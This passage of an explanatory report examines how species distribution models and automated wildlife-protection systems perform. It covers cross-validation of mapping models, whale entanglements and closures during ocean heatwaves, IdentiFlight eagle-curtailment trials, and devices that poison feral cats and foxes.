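| Algorithm | Share of predictions with AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 79% |
| Combined prediction | 69% |
| Maxent | 68% |
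| Random forest | 65% |
| Neural network | 64% |
| Range envelope | 46% |

Maps made of random numbers would score above 0.5 about half the time, so these shares are less impressive than they may look. Combining the algorithms did not solve the problem, which suggests they tend to fail on the same species and regions. The difference in climate between the two quarters affected performance more than the distance between them or the choice of algorithm.

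Most of the algorithms badly overpredicted in the new region, predicting that trees with narrow ranges would be present at most of the plots. The exception was the range envelope, which accepts a place only if its conditions fall within the limits already recorded for the species. The sardine models predicted few fish in the warm southern water, where trawls caught many. The tree maps could weaken protection in the same way as an inflated occupancy estimate. The sardine maps could lead an agency to leave an occupied area out of a protected zone.

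Charney and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses such a model to draw reserve boundaries in an unsampled region. For about one species in three, the reserve would probably contain fewer sites with the species than an area chosen at random would. They suggest that the manager might do better by circling areas on a paper map based on personal knowledge of the species.

The one-in-three figure comes from a hard test. Splitting the records at the median leaves much of the climate in which a species can live out of the training data, so the models often had to extend a curve from one side of its peak, as the lizard models above did. Training on three quarters of the region and testing on the remaining quarter might have given better results. The team also used the software's default settings and left out soil and elevation. Many practitioners do the same, however, and a review of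 more than 200 papers that used this software found that default settings were common.

### Species that people have moved

Introducing a species to another continent tests whether its native range predicts where else it can live. Charney and colleagues summarise one such test, involving five South African dung beetle species introduced to Australia. Models based on the native ranges worked well for two species but not for the other three. Five species are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the result shows that model performance can differ even among closely comparable introductions.

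One possible reason is that predators, competitors or a mountain range keep a species out of places whose climate would suit it. A model fitted to its native range will treat those places as unsuitable. If the species escapes these limits in a new region, it can spread into areas that the map shows as safe, where people may not be looking for it. Planners who want to move trees to match a future climate also assume that the trees' climatic requirements will stay constant, and Boiffin and colleagues (2017) note that empirical evidence for this assumption is rare.

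In a study of three introduced woody plants, also summarised by Charney and colleagues, models trained on both native and introduced ranges predicted the introduced range better than models trained on the native range alone. Training on both ranges helps an agency track an invasion but is less useful for preventing one, because records from the introduced range exist only after the species has arrived.

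### Can a different split give an honest score?

Developers usually have no later survey or second continent to test on, so they test on part of the data they have. In cross-validation, they split the data into several parts, hold out each part in turn for testing, train on the rest and combine the scores. As with camera images, a random split leaves most test records close to training records, so spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas instead.

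Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how much this choice can matter. They mapped forest biomass (the weight of living trees per hectare) rather than a species' range, but the statistical problem is the same. They used a random forest to predict biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain, with data from 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots across five central African countries.

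The model explained 53% of the variation in biomass under random cross-validation, but 14% when the team held out each of 44 clusters of plots in turn. The typical error rose from 19% to 26% of average biomass, compared with 27.7% for a model that always predicted the average.

The team then tested the model on single map squares after removing all training data within a given distance. The model explained about 50% of the variation in biomass with nothing removed, about 15% with a 50-kilometre radius removed, and almost none beyond 100 kilometres. A model that used only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one with all the satellite and climate data. The combination of inputs was nearly unique to each place, so the model could use it to locate a square roughly and predict a biomass close to that of its neighbours.

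Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that the method does not measure the accuracy of the whole map. A map's accuracy is its average over all its squares, many of which may be close to a training record. Spatial cross-validation tests the model only far from its training data, often under conditions it has not seen, so the score will be too pessimistic if most of the map is near a record.

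They demonstrated this with an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They trained a model on 500 squares from the map, calculated the model's true error over the whole map, and compared it with the error estimated by each kind of cross-validation. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the training squares.

Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread evenly or at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The spatial methods overestimated the error in all three cases, and removing the training data around each test point overestimated it severely. A separate random sample of the map, used only for testing, gave unbiased estimates in every case. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that such a sample is the only sound way to validate a map and that nobody should use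 spatial cross-validation to do so.

The two results are compatible. Ploton and colleagues had densely packed plots with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic in roughly that situation. Wildlife records are often clustered as well, because people collect them near roads, towns and research stations. The advice to take a new random sample is sound, but following it may be too expensive, particularly in remote areas, where errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

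In their May 2026 preprint *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer propose a compromise for cases without such a sample. They measure how far each square of the map lies from its nearest training record, then split the data so that test records lie at similar distances from the records used for training. If a typical map square is 40 kilometres from the nearest record, the matched split would aim to test the model at about that distance. A random split of clustered records might test it at 2 kilometres, and a split into large blocks at 150 kilometres.

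Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the Amazon experiment, and again found that random splits overestimated model accuracy when records were clustered. Spatial splits mostly underestimated it, except when the model had to predict a separate region. They recommend the matched splits as the most reliable across these situations. Linnenbrink helped develop one of the methods for making them, so tests by other groups would be useful.

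The right accuracy score depends on where someone will use the map. An agency choosing between two valleys in a well-surveyed park needs to know the map's accuracy near existing records, while one that plans to use the same map across the border needs a score from regions held out of training. An average for the whole map can mislead both agencies. Errors in one map can also carry over into others. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, note that global maps are often free to download and that researchers use them to produce further maps and indicators.

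No way of splitting old records, however, can reveal a relation that changes later, as it did for the sardines during the heatwave.

### Frogs and compensation for an Amazon dam

The Santo Antônio dam on the Madeira River in Brazil began operating in March 2012 and flooded more than 200 square kilometres of primary rainforest. Brazilian law requires the developers of such projects to compensate for the damage by supporting protected areas. Distribution models could in principle show which reserves suit the species that lose habitat, and some specialists had suggested that licensing agencies use them for this. Carneiro, Lima and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Limitations to the Use of Species-Distribution Models for Environmental-Impact Assessments*, using frogs recorded in the surveys for the dam's licence.

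Carneiro and colleagues looked for frog species recorded in Brazil only in or right beside an area to be flooded. They found 16, of which 14 had fewer than ten records. Some were probably new to science, so museums and databases could not supply more records of them. The researchers conclude that distribution models are least likely to be accurate for the tropical species most in need of conservation.

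Consultants had surveyed the frogs near the dam, as the licensing rules required, but the 21 reserves due to receive compensation were spread over a much wider area. The team fitted a model for each target species and used a similarity index called MESS to compare conditions at the survey sites with those in the reserves. For every target species, at least one reserve had a variable outside the training range. The suitability score for such a reserve depends on how the software extends the model's curves beyond the training data, so it is a poor basis for including or excluding the reserve.

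"At least one of 21" is a modest finding on its own, since the other reserves might have had familiar conditions throughout. But a map can be wrong even where conditions are familiar. The team also modelled *Allobates nidicola*, a frog known only from the land between the Purus and Madeira rivers. The model rated the area near the mouth of the Amazon, where the frog does not occur, as more suitable than the area where it does. Rivers and past climates, which the model did not include, may have kept the frog out of other suitable areas. A company could therefore pay to protect a high-scoring reserve where the frog displaced by its dam does not live.

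Carneiro and colleagues documented unreliable predictions, but they do not report that anyone chose a reserve because of a model. They judge that in many cases a model is unlikely to do better than expert opinion. They mainly recommend surveying a much wider area before licensing, so that the model no longer has to extrapolate to the reserves the agency must choose from.

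## Case reports from marine protection during rapid ocean change

The studies of sardines, trees and frogs found wrong predictions but did not trace them to an injured or dead animal. The marine case reports begin with whales and turtles that ships or fishing gear had killed or injured. In each case below, unusually warm water changed where the animals went. Few of the rules meant to protect them came from a fitted model, though, so most of this evidence is about outdated sightings and habits.

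### Right whales in a gulf without protection

North Atlantic right whales give birth off the south-eastern United States in winter, then swim north to feed on tiny crustaceans called copepods off New England and Canada. For decades, many of them spent the summer in the Bay of Fundy, and Canada concentrated its protection there and off southern Nova Scotia. Canada relied on past surveys. Observers had found whales in the same waters year after year, so nobody needed a model to predict where they would be the next summer.

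After about 2010, the copepods moved as the ocean warmed. The whales gradually shifted their feeding from the Bay of Fundy to the Gulf of St Lawrence, according to Global News' *Slow but steady growth in population of North Atlantic right whales* (2025), and scientists have also seen them gather off New York and New Jersey. The Gulf had busy shipping lanes and a large snow crab fishery, but no speed limits or closures for right whales. In 2017, people found 12 right whales dead there. Ships or fishing gear had killed most of those that veterinarians could examine closely. This case almost fits this report's definition of overexposure to risk, but protection relied on old surveys instead of a model.

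Greater search effort could explain part of the increase in right whale sightings in the Gulf, but not all of it, because the same animals disappeared from one bay and turned up in another. Observers recognise individual whales, and surveys now find over 90% of the population each year, according to NEPM's *North Atlantic right whale population struggles to rebound* (2026). The date of the move is less certain, because some whales could have fed in the Gulf before anyone looked for them there.

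Deaths are harder to count. NOAA, the US agency responsible for marine life, recorded 43 deaths, 41 serious injuries and 92 other injured or sick whales from 2017 to 2026, according to UA.News' *North Atlantic right whale population declines to 382*. But NOAA says people detect only about a third of deaths, according to Infobae's *La población de ballenas francas del Atlántico Norte cayó un 20%* (2026), which would put the total at about 130. Extra survey flights could also partly explain a sudden rise in recorded carcasses.

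The population estimate is a better check because it uses repeated sightings of living whales. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* found a sharp decrease between 2015 and 2020. Ship strikes and fishing gear probably do not account for all of it. *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops, alarming scientists*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, puts the loss from 2010 to 2020 at about 25% and describes poor births in the same years. Underfed whales have fewer calves, so the change in food may have both led whales into danger and reduced births.

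#### Closures that follow the whales

Canada slowed ships and closed crab grounds in the Gulf during the 2017 season, and from 2018 it tied further closures to detections. Under later versions of the rules, the government closes the surrounding waters to crab and lobster gear for 15 days when an aircraft crew sees a right whale or an underwater microphone picks up its call. If a right whale is detected again late in that period, the government can extend the closure for the rest of the season. The rules don't require predicting where the whales will feed, but they do require monitoring wherever whales might go, because fishing continues in unmonitored waters even when whales are present.

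The first year's result was misleading, since nine dead right whales were found in Canadian waters in 2019 after none in 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *One of the world's rarest whales that makes the Atlantic its home* (2025) reports that the population grew slowly from 2020 and that Philip Hamilton of the New England Aquarium considered Canada's measures especially important. He may well be right, but there is no second population without such measures for comparison, and births and food supplies changed over the same years.

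In November 2026 the scientists estimated that there were 382 right whales in 2025, seven fewer than their current estimate of 389 for 2024. NEPM reports that this difference is within the margin of error of 11. The scientists revise earlier years as new sightings come in, and the figure they first published for 2024 was 384, which would have put the loss at two. The population is about a fifth below its 2011 peak of 483. There were 24 births in the 2025–2026 season, the most since 2009, according to Global News' *Strong calving season provides glimmer of hope for endangered right whales*.

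A year without known deaths is weak evidence of safety. As of October 2025, the scientists had detected none that year. If each dead whale has a one-in-three chance of being found, three deaths would all go unnoticed about 30% of the time.

Where a whale is found can also mislead. In January 2026, a four-year-old male was found dead off North Carolina, entangled in snow crab gear from Canada. A count of deaths in Canadian waters would leave him out and make Canada's closures look more effective than they were.

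Protection in the United States still depends partly on where whales used to be. Only ships of 65 feet or more must slow down in designated zones. Global News reports that additional measures are paused until 2028. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend the pause to 2035, and the bill was before the Senate in November 2026. If the whales move again before the pause ends, new rules might not be adopted until years later.

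### Humpbacks and the late crab season

Off California, most crab gear used to be in the water when few whales were there. The Dungeness crab season normally runs from November to mid-July, and boats land most of the catch soon after the opening. Humpback whales leave for the tropics in late autumn and return in early spring. Whales can become entangled in the rope that connects each trap to a surface buoy, which can catch in the mouth or around the tail or a flipper. The assumption that this would seldom happen came from custom rather than a model, and nobody checked each year that the two seasons still barely overlapped.

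The marine heatwave of 2014 to 2016, in which the sardine models failed, changed what the whales ate and where they found it. In *Habitat compression and ecosystem shifts*, Santora, Mantua and colleagues (2020) measured how much surface water at or below 12°C remained off central California. The number of squares on their map grid with such water fell from 690 in March 2013 to 147 in March 2014, 17 in March 2015 and none in March 2016. By May some cool water had returned, but only in a narrow band along the coast, a pattern the researchers call habitat compression.

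Krill, which gather along the edge of the continental shelf, became scarce in 2015, while young anchovies reached record numbers. In the team's yearly surveys, humpbacks were mostly offshore in 2014 but mostly over the shelf, where the traps are, in 2015 and 2016.

The heatwave also led to a long bloom of toxic algae. The toxin, domoic acid, built up in the crabs, so California delayed the 2015–16 season until late March. The delay protected people who eat crab but moved the peak of fishing to April and May, just as the whales arrived.

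Confirmed whale entanglements on the US West Coast rose from about 10 a year before 2014 to 50 in 2015 and more than 60 in 2016. Most of the whales were humpbacks, some from threatened or endangered populations. Investigators could not identify the gear in most cases, but when they could, it came most often from the Dungeness crab fishery.

The late opening can't have started the rise in entanglements, although many people blamed it, because entanglements had already increased in 2014 and again in 2015, before the delay. Santora and colleagues conclude that the delay was one of several factors. They describe the changes in the ecosystem as a "plausible, although unconfirmed" explanation for the rest.

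The team is cautious because of two of its own findings. The area of cool water had shrunk about as much in 1994–1996, when entanglements stayed low, so compression alone is not enough to raise them. The spring 2014 survey also found no move towards the shore, although entanglements began to rise that autumn. The team infers that the whales moved later in the year.

Still, they argue that managers should have weighed the risk to whales more carefully before reopening the fishery, and that some high-risk areas might then have stayed closed. Monitoring programmes had recorded the warm water, the scarce krill and the whales' movements, but there were few ways to combine this information for the people who set the season.

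#### Fishing effort, whale numbers and reports

More fishing could also have increased entanglements. Samhouri, Feist and colleagues (2021), in *Marine heatwave challenges solutions to human–wildlife conflict*, checked this with about 370,000 satellite positions from more than 280 crab boats. They combined these with predicted whale distributions to calculate how much boats and whales overlapped. From the 2015 season, the overlap more than doubled for blue whales and tripled for humpbacks. Fishing increased too, but much less than the predicted presence of whales on the fishing grounds.

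The index is based on predicted whales, so this case does involve a fitted model, used to explain the harm afterwards. The team had compared the models with independent aerial, ship and whale-watching data, which is reassuring. But confirmed entanglements rose ninefold, far more than the overlap did, which leaves much of the increase to be explained by other causes. The models also did not account for growth in the whale populations.

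Humpbacks have been recovering since commercial whaling ended. Ingman, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling changes in baleen whale seasonal abundance, timing of migration*, used 24 years of daily counts from an island off San Francisco. These counts are useful because trained observers make them regardless of public interest in whales. Over the period, humpback sightings rose and the whales arrived earlier without leaving earlier, so they spent longer near fishing gear. Higher numbers and earlier arrival were both associated with entanglements, numbers more strongly, but together they explained only about 16% of the variation.

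Even these counts are incomplete, because before 2013 the observers did not record the days when they looked and saw nothing. The team had to use weather records to infer when the observers had probably been watching.

A later analysis, *Whale Entanglements Disentangled Through the Lens of Cumulative Habitat Compression* (Santora, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026), adjusted about 25 years of entanglement reports for the size of the humpback population. Reports were still highest in years with little cool water. Population growth can explain a long-term rise, but not a sudden jump like the one in 2015 and 2016.

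The share of entanglements that people report can change, however. When whales feed close to shore, more people can see them, including passengers on whale-watching tours in places such as Monterey Bay. Suppose that 40 whales get entangled in a normal year and people notice and report a quarter of them, which gives 10 reports. If a heatwave doubles the number of entangled whales to 80 and they are close enough to shore for people to notice half of them, the number of reports quadruples to 40, even though entanglements have only doubled.

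Habitat compression may also distort the population figures. Researchers estimate humpback numbers from repeated sightings of known individuals, and some estimates for heatwave years implied biologically implausible growth of more than 30%. The 2026 team suggests in ECO Magazine's *Risk of Whale Entanglement in Fishing Gear* that whales crowded near the shore are easier to find again. If the population estimates are too high in warm years, adjusting for population size will hide part of the real effect of compression, whereas the extra reporting exaggerates it. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to know which is larger.

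#### Would other closures have worked?

Samhouri and colleagues also simulated 18 alternative sets of restrictions for each season from 2009 to 2019. None would have fully offset the effect of the heatwave. A late opening combined with a statewide spring closure reduced the risk to whales the most, by more than half on average. Limiting spring fishing to shallow water increased the risk, because the simulated boats moved towards the coast, where the whales were. This result depends on the assumption that boats would move rather than stop fishing.

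The simulated closures with the largest effect also cost much more during the heatwave. The table shows average results for scenarios that included a statewide spring closure.

| | Before the heatwave | During the heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk to blue whales | about 50% | about 65% |
| Reduction in risk to humpbacks | about 30% | about 45% |
| Loss of fishing revenue | 10% | 35% |

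Since the heatwave, California has set up a risk assessment programme in which officials, fishers, scientists and conservation groups review whale numbers, entanglements, ocean conditions and fishing. Their assessments guide decisions to delay, restrict or close the fishery. In 2019 the season ended early, in mid-April, after a legal settlement. Modelled risk fell that year, but so did the predicted number of whales on the fishing grounds, so it is hard to attribute the lower risk to the closure alone.

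Entanglements have not returned to their old level. NOAA Fisheries' *Cold Water Signals Along West Coast Could Help Assess Whale Entanglement Risk* (2026) reports more than 30 entangled humpbacks in each of the past few years. Lost traps may add to the danger. Salmon boats used to snag many of these traps on their lines and remove them, but California's salmon fishery has been closed for three years.

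The 2026 team recommends using forecasts of cool-water habitat as an early warning. Forecasts available in January 2024 correctly indicated that there would be little cool water that year, and 31 humpbacks became entangled. That is weak support for a warning system if neighbouring years had similar totals. Brodie, Pozo Buil and colleagues ran a longer test that covers the heatwave (*Ecological forecasts for marine resource management during climate extremes*, 2023). Of 193 retrospective forecasts for the heatwave months, 94% correctly predicted high compression, but most of the misses came at the start, in early 2014. A warning would have been most useful then, because by 2015 it was widely known that the water was warm.

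### Loggerhead turtles and rules based on temperature

In southern California, the US fisheries service had expected warm water to bring animals into danger. Boats there catch swordfish in drift gillnets, which hang in the open sea and can also entangle endangered loggerhead turtles. On-board observers have recorded 16 loggerheads in these nets since 1990, all in southern California and all in unusually warm water. In 2003 the service created a conservation area that it must close to the nets between June and August if an El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) is under way or forecast and the water off southern California is also warmer than normal. To decide on a June closure, officials look at water temperatures in March and April.

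Welch, Hazen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Environmental indicators to reduce loggerhead turtle bycatch offshore of Southern California* that the rule came from a qualitative reading of a few catches, without a fitted model or an exact temperature threshold. No one knows why the turtles come. They may travel north from Mexico or east from the central Pacific, and their body size and chemical composition suggest the central Pacific. If the route matters, a warm year with different currents might not bring them.

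Six El Niño events occurred from 2003 to 2017, but the service closed the area for full months only during the heatwave, in August 2014 and from June to August in 2015 and 2016. It announced another closure in May 2019 in the Federal Register's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; the Highly Migratory Species Fishery; Closure* (2019).

The rule did lead to closures in the unusual years, but it may have ended them too early. An aerial survey recorded 215 loggerheads in September and October 2015, after that year's closure had ended on 31 August. Turtles can therefore be present in large numbers when the rule no longer allows a closure. The survey does not show that any turtles died because the closure had ended, since that would depend on where boats set their nets in those months.

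Uneven search effort makes the link with temperature look more certain than it is. The aerial survey, a public hotline for sightings and a satellite-tagging study all began in 2015, in the middle of the heatwave. Welch and colleagues had no sightings for seven of the 15 years from 2003 to 2017. They ran one of their analyses twice, once counting those years as having no turtles and once leaving them out, and kept only the patterns that appeared both times. This check is sensible, but it cannot replace surveys in cool years.

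The team proposed a more precise trigger, later named TOTAL, which recommends closure when the local temperature, averaged over the previous six months, is more than 0.77°C above normal. They set this threshold at the lowest monthly value from the months before the closures of 2014–2016. An average cannot be lower than its lowest month, so the tool was bound to recommend those closures again, and they cannot be used to test it. The catches recorded since 1990 are a fairer test. This trigger gave the best balance between avoiding those catches and keeping the fishery open, but there were only 16 catches.

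Brodie and colleagues later showed that temperature forecasts could have predicted the 2015 and 2016 closures almost a year ahead. The forecasts predict only water temperature, so their success is no new evidence on whether turtles follow it.

TurtleWatch is a map that helps longline boats from Hawaii avoid catching loggerhead turtles. It marks waters in a temperature range that loggerheads prefer, and following it is voluntary. Howell and colleagues, who developed it, reported that in early 2007 boats moved into the waters the map advised against but caught loggerheads at a lower rate than before. This shows that turtles may be scarce in water of the expected temperature, though one season can't show that the map was wrong.

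EcoCast, a daily map for the California gillnet boats, depends much more on fitted models. It combines distribution models for swordfish with models for animals the crews want to avoid, including leatherback turtles and sea lions but not loggerheads. Such a tool can use current ocean data to locate familiar conditions each day, but the data do not help if the animals' response to those conditions has changed, as the sardines' did.

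The loggerhead closure may soon apply again. Turtle Island Restoration Network's *Rising Pacific Ocean temperatures trigger legal requirement to protect loggerhead sea turtles* reports that NOAA predicted an El Niño from June 2026 to February 2027. The campaign group argues that the forecast requires a closure, although the rule also depends on local temperatures. Brodie and colleagues note that gillnet fishing has declined so much that TOTAL may no longer be needed. With so few nets in the water, turtle catches could stay at zero even if the closure came in the wrong months, so a lack of catches will be hard to interpret.

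## Field trials of devices and patrols that act on predictions

In most of the marine cases, the protection that failed was based on old sightings or habits. The systems in this section, by contrast, use a model's output every day to stop wind turbines, release poison, warn villages or send out patrols. An error can therefore change the danger to an animal or a person within minutes, often before anyone has looked at the output.

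### Cameras that stop turbines for eagles

IdentiFlight is a commercial system that detects eagles near wind turbines and stops the turbines they might hit. According to *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary*, each unit has eight fixed wide-angle cameras that pick up moving objects, and a movable stereo camera that estimates an object's distance and photographs it ten times a second. Software then classifies objects within a kilometre as eagles or something else. The Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, where golden and bald eagles are common, installed 47 units in stages from May 2018. McClure (2018) explains that its operator, Duke Energy, was trying to reduce collisions as part of a settlement after a federal prosecution.

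The operator chooses the rule for stopping a turbine. *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule used in Wyoming, which relied on two imaginary cylinders around each turbine. The system stopped the turbine whenever an object entered the inner cylinder and the system was at least 90% confident that the object was an eagle. The inner cylinder had a radius of 150 metres for most of the trial. Between the inner cylinder and the outer one, which had a radius of 350 metres, the system stopped the turbine only if the bird's speed and direction would bring it to the turbine within a set time, at first 10 seconds and later 15. An eagle can still die if the cameras don't detect it, the software misclassifies it as another bird, or the turbine slows too late.

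#### The dispute over the Wyoming trial

*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Roleck and colleagues, 2021) compared eagle deaths at Top of the World with those at a wind farm 15 kilometres away that had no automated curtailment. After the system was installed, deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at the other wind farm. If deaths at Top of the World would also have risen by 113% without the system, the actual number was 0.37/2.13, or about 17%, of the number expected. On this basis, the paper reports a reduction of 82%, with a confidence interval from 75% to 89%.

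Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, objected that the study compared a four-year average with a single later year, without accounting for variation in deaths between years, and drew a causal conclusion from one treated site. The study had no evidence that the neighbour's increase would also have occurred at Top of the World, and the size of that increase depended heavily on the date chosen to separate "before" from "after". The data also omitted seven of the 42 reported eagle deaths. Huso and Dalthorp estimated a 50% reduction, with an interval from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase.

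McClure, Rolek and colleagues replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* (2023) that the missing carcasses lay outside the search areas or had been found by chance. They had fixed the dividing date in advance, and they accused their critics of demanding more replication than the critics' own recent work contained. They also pointed out that the reanalysis ignored the neighbouring wind farm. Leaving out the chance finds seems right, because a death rate estimated from scheduled searches should count only what those searches find. The argument about the neighbouring farm is harder to settle.

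The 2022 analysis had already addressed some of the objections by comparing 66 identical turbines at each site, excluding the year of installation, and adding data from 2020.

| | Before (four years) | After (about 16 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcasses found at Top of the World | 18 | 2 |
| Carcasses found at the neighbour | 7 | 4 |
| Estimated deaths per year at Top of the World | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Estimated deaths per year at the neighbour | 1.8 | 3.9 |

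The estimated reduction was now 85%, but the interval ran from 12% to 100%. McClure and colleagues accept that their first interval was too narrow.

The cameras' estimated effect depends heavily on the four carcasses found at the neighbouring site in the later period. If deaths at Top of the World had risen in the same proportion as at the neighbour, it would have killed about 9.5 eagles a year without the cameras, over twice its earlier rate. Technicians also searched the neighbour less often in the later period, every 56 days instead of every 30, and suspended searches there from August to October 2020. The estimate of the neighbour's later death rate ranges from 0.8 to 8.8 eagles a year.

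Without the neighbour, the estimated rate at Top of the World still falls by about two thirds. If the old rate had continued, searchers would have found two or fewer carcasses by chance about 7% of the time. A real reduction is therefore likely, though eagles could have become scarcer around the site for other reasons. The size of the reduction is poorly known, so neither 82% nor 85% is a safe figure to use in planning for another wind farm.

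#### Ravens in California

In *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023) tested IdentiFlight for a year at the Manzana wind farm, on the edge of the Mojave Desert. The system recorded its stop orders but did not carry them out. Raptor biologists identified the birds from the images without knowing what the software had decided.

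The software correctly classified 77% of the eagle records and 85% of the others, but only about one in seven of its stop orders was for an eagle (850, compared with 5,439 for other things). Common ravens caused most of the false orders. An earlier winter survey had found them to be more than 140 times as numerous as golden eagles in the deserts of southern California. As in the earlier example of the rare cat, a modest error rate produces mostly false reports when the target is heavily outnumbered.

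The supplier changed the system several times during the year. The table gives error rates calculated from the study's counts.

| Version | Eagle records missed | Other records called eagles |
|---|---|---|
| Original, using features such as size and colour | 9% | 15% |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% |
| Neural network, with oily residue on the lenses | 35% | 9% |
| Neural network with an override | 16% | 23% |
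| Neural network trained on more images | 10% | 16% |

The first neural network was meant to stop the system from mistaking ravens for eagles. It did so, but it missed more than three times as large a share of the eagle records. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have considered the update an improvement. Operators notice false stops because they reduce electricity output and wear out the machinery, but they learn of a missed eagle only if somebody finds a carcass.

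False stop orders rose from about 33 a week with the first version to 272 with the last, although the two versions had almost the same error rates. By then, the cameras were recording about three times as many other birds and objects each week. Error rates from one season would have been a poor predictor of how often the turbines would stop in another.

Turbines at Manzana also take about 60 seconds to slow, compared with as little as 20 at another North American site. An eagle flying at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds and 900 metres in 60, so on the slower turbines the system would have to recognise it near the limit of its one-kilometre range. A stopping rule copied from a site with faster turbines could therefore fail even if the software recognised every eagle.

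Duerr and colleagues could test only birds the cameras had tracked, so their figures leave out any eagle the system never detected. The records, taken about once a second, are also not independent, because one long flight contributes many of them. Since the orders did not stop any turbines, the study provides no direct evidence about deaths.

#### Blind spots in Tasmania

The best-documented harm comes from Cattle Hill, a 48-turbine wind farm in the Tasmanian highlands. *Assessment of effectiveness of the IdentiFlight® avian detection system* (Rogers, 2022) describes a trial there by the operator, Goldwind. IdentiFlight's developers had trained it on American golden eagles, and Goldwind did not assume it would recognise the endangered Tasmanian wedge-tailed eagle. The cameras collected local images for about four months, and experts identified the difficult birds. False stops fell significantly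 after a new neural network replaced the American one.

White-bellied sea eagles were at first too rare to provide enough training images, so Goldwind set the system to treat any unidentified bird with a similar wingspan as an eagle. Goldwind accepted extra stops for cormorants and swans to safeguard a protected species that the model could not yet recognise.

Three wedge-tailed eagles nevertheless died in the first 27 months. The first died after an operator accidentally overrode the system's stop command while restarting a turbine by hand. The second died in dense forest near turbines 45 and 46. Goldwind had identified this area as a risk from the beginning, but considered these turbines protected because the system stopped them so often. Its investigation found that trees hid any eagle that approached from the south or south-west below 70 metres. The third died at turbine 46 because of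 the same blind spot.

This is overexposure to risk in nearly the exact sense used here. The stops showed that the system was protecting the eagles it could see, and staff took them as evidence that it was protecting eagles in general. The danger also changed with the season. In winter, without rising warm air, the eagles hunted from perches and their average flight height fell below the tips of the blades. The classifier was not at fault in the forest, because it never received an image of the bird. (The evidence for the second death is weaker than for the third, since the injuries fitted a collision but nobody could confirm one.)

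Goldwind's *Annual Environmental Review* (2025) reports that a 30-metre camera tower, installed in October 2023, now provides a view over the trees, and that no more eagles have died at those two turbines, where four collisions had occurred in all. In October 2024, another eagle died near turbine 42, where a large tree blocked a different camera's view. This was the second death there. Goldwind removed the tree the following April, but the camera still can't see the whole area it is supposed to protect.

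Together the two reports mention at least eight dead eagles by mid-2025. Before construction, the developers had predicted up to 11 by the end of the third year of full operation. That comparison favours the system, but there was no similar wind farm without cameras to compare it with. The prediction was also based on ten eagles and four nests on the site, whereas up to 15 eagles were using it by 2022 and there were seven nests when full operation began. Rogers reasonably argues that the cameras have therefore done better than the comparison suggests, although the system's supplier reviewed drafts of this report by its customer.

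*Bird collisions with wind generators in China* notes that fog, rain and poor light also impair ordinary and stereo cameras. A wind farm with frequent fog would need its own test, even if its eagles looked like those in the training images.

### Devices that poison invasive predators

Feral cats and foxes have contributed to the extinction of many Australian mammals, and bait left in the open can kill native animals as well as the predators. Automated devices are designed to spare native animals by releasing poison only when they detect a target. The Felixer uses range-finding sensors to assess the size, shape and movement of a passing animal. If these match a cat or fox, it sprays poisonous gel onto the animal's fur, which the animal swallows when it grooms itself.

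*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports a six-week trial of 20 of these devices in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in South Australia. The devices fired 33 times, always at cats, and the team estimated that they killed nearly two thirds of the cats in the paddock. They did not fire at any of the 1,024 other animals, people and vehicles that passed, including native bettongs and bilbies.

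With none in 1,024 passes by bettongs and vehicles, the true rate of wrong firings for that mix was probably below about 0.3%. The figure applies only to that mix and provides almost no information about the risk to quolls. A vehicle is easy to tell from a cat, and a hopping bettong moves quite differently, but a quoll, a native marsupial predator, is about the size of a cat and walks on four legs.

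Alsini reports a much smaller field test of an automated station that offers bait to wild canids. The station identified animals with 90% accuracy and offered 19 baits, of which target animals took seven. Nineteen offers are far too few to show that such a device is safe. A station that gave one bait in ten to the wrong species would still have about a 14% chance of making 19 offers without a mistake. The 90% figure also combines two very different errors, missing a fox that may return the next night and giving a native animal poison that could kill it.

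#### Choosing when to release the poison

A developer can state this difference as a rule. Let p be the chance that the animal is a target, B the benefit of poisoning a target and H the harm of poisoning a native animal. Releasing the poison is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If poisoning a quoll is 19 times as bad as poisoning a fox is good, the device should poison an animal only when p, the estimated probability that it is a fox, is above 0.95. The ratio of 19 is a value judgement that the people responsible for the land have to make. The rule also requires p to be well calibrated.

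Suppose a device has two settings (all figures are invented). The loose setting offers bait on 90% of fox visits and 2% of quoll visits, and the strict setting on 60% and 0.2%. Two sites each have 100 fox visits a season. The first also has 50 quoll visits, and the second has 2,000.

| Site and setting | Fox visits with bait offered | Quoll visits with bait offered |
|---|---|---|
| First site, loose | 90 | 1 |
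| First site, strict | 60 | 0.1 |
| Second site, loose | 90 | 40 |
| Second site, strict | 60 | 4 |

The strict setting offers quolls more bait at the second site than the loose setting did at the first, even though the model is no worse at recognising either animal.

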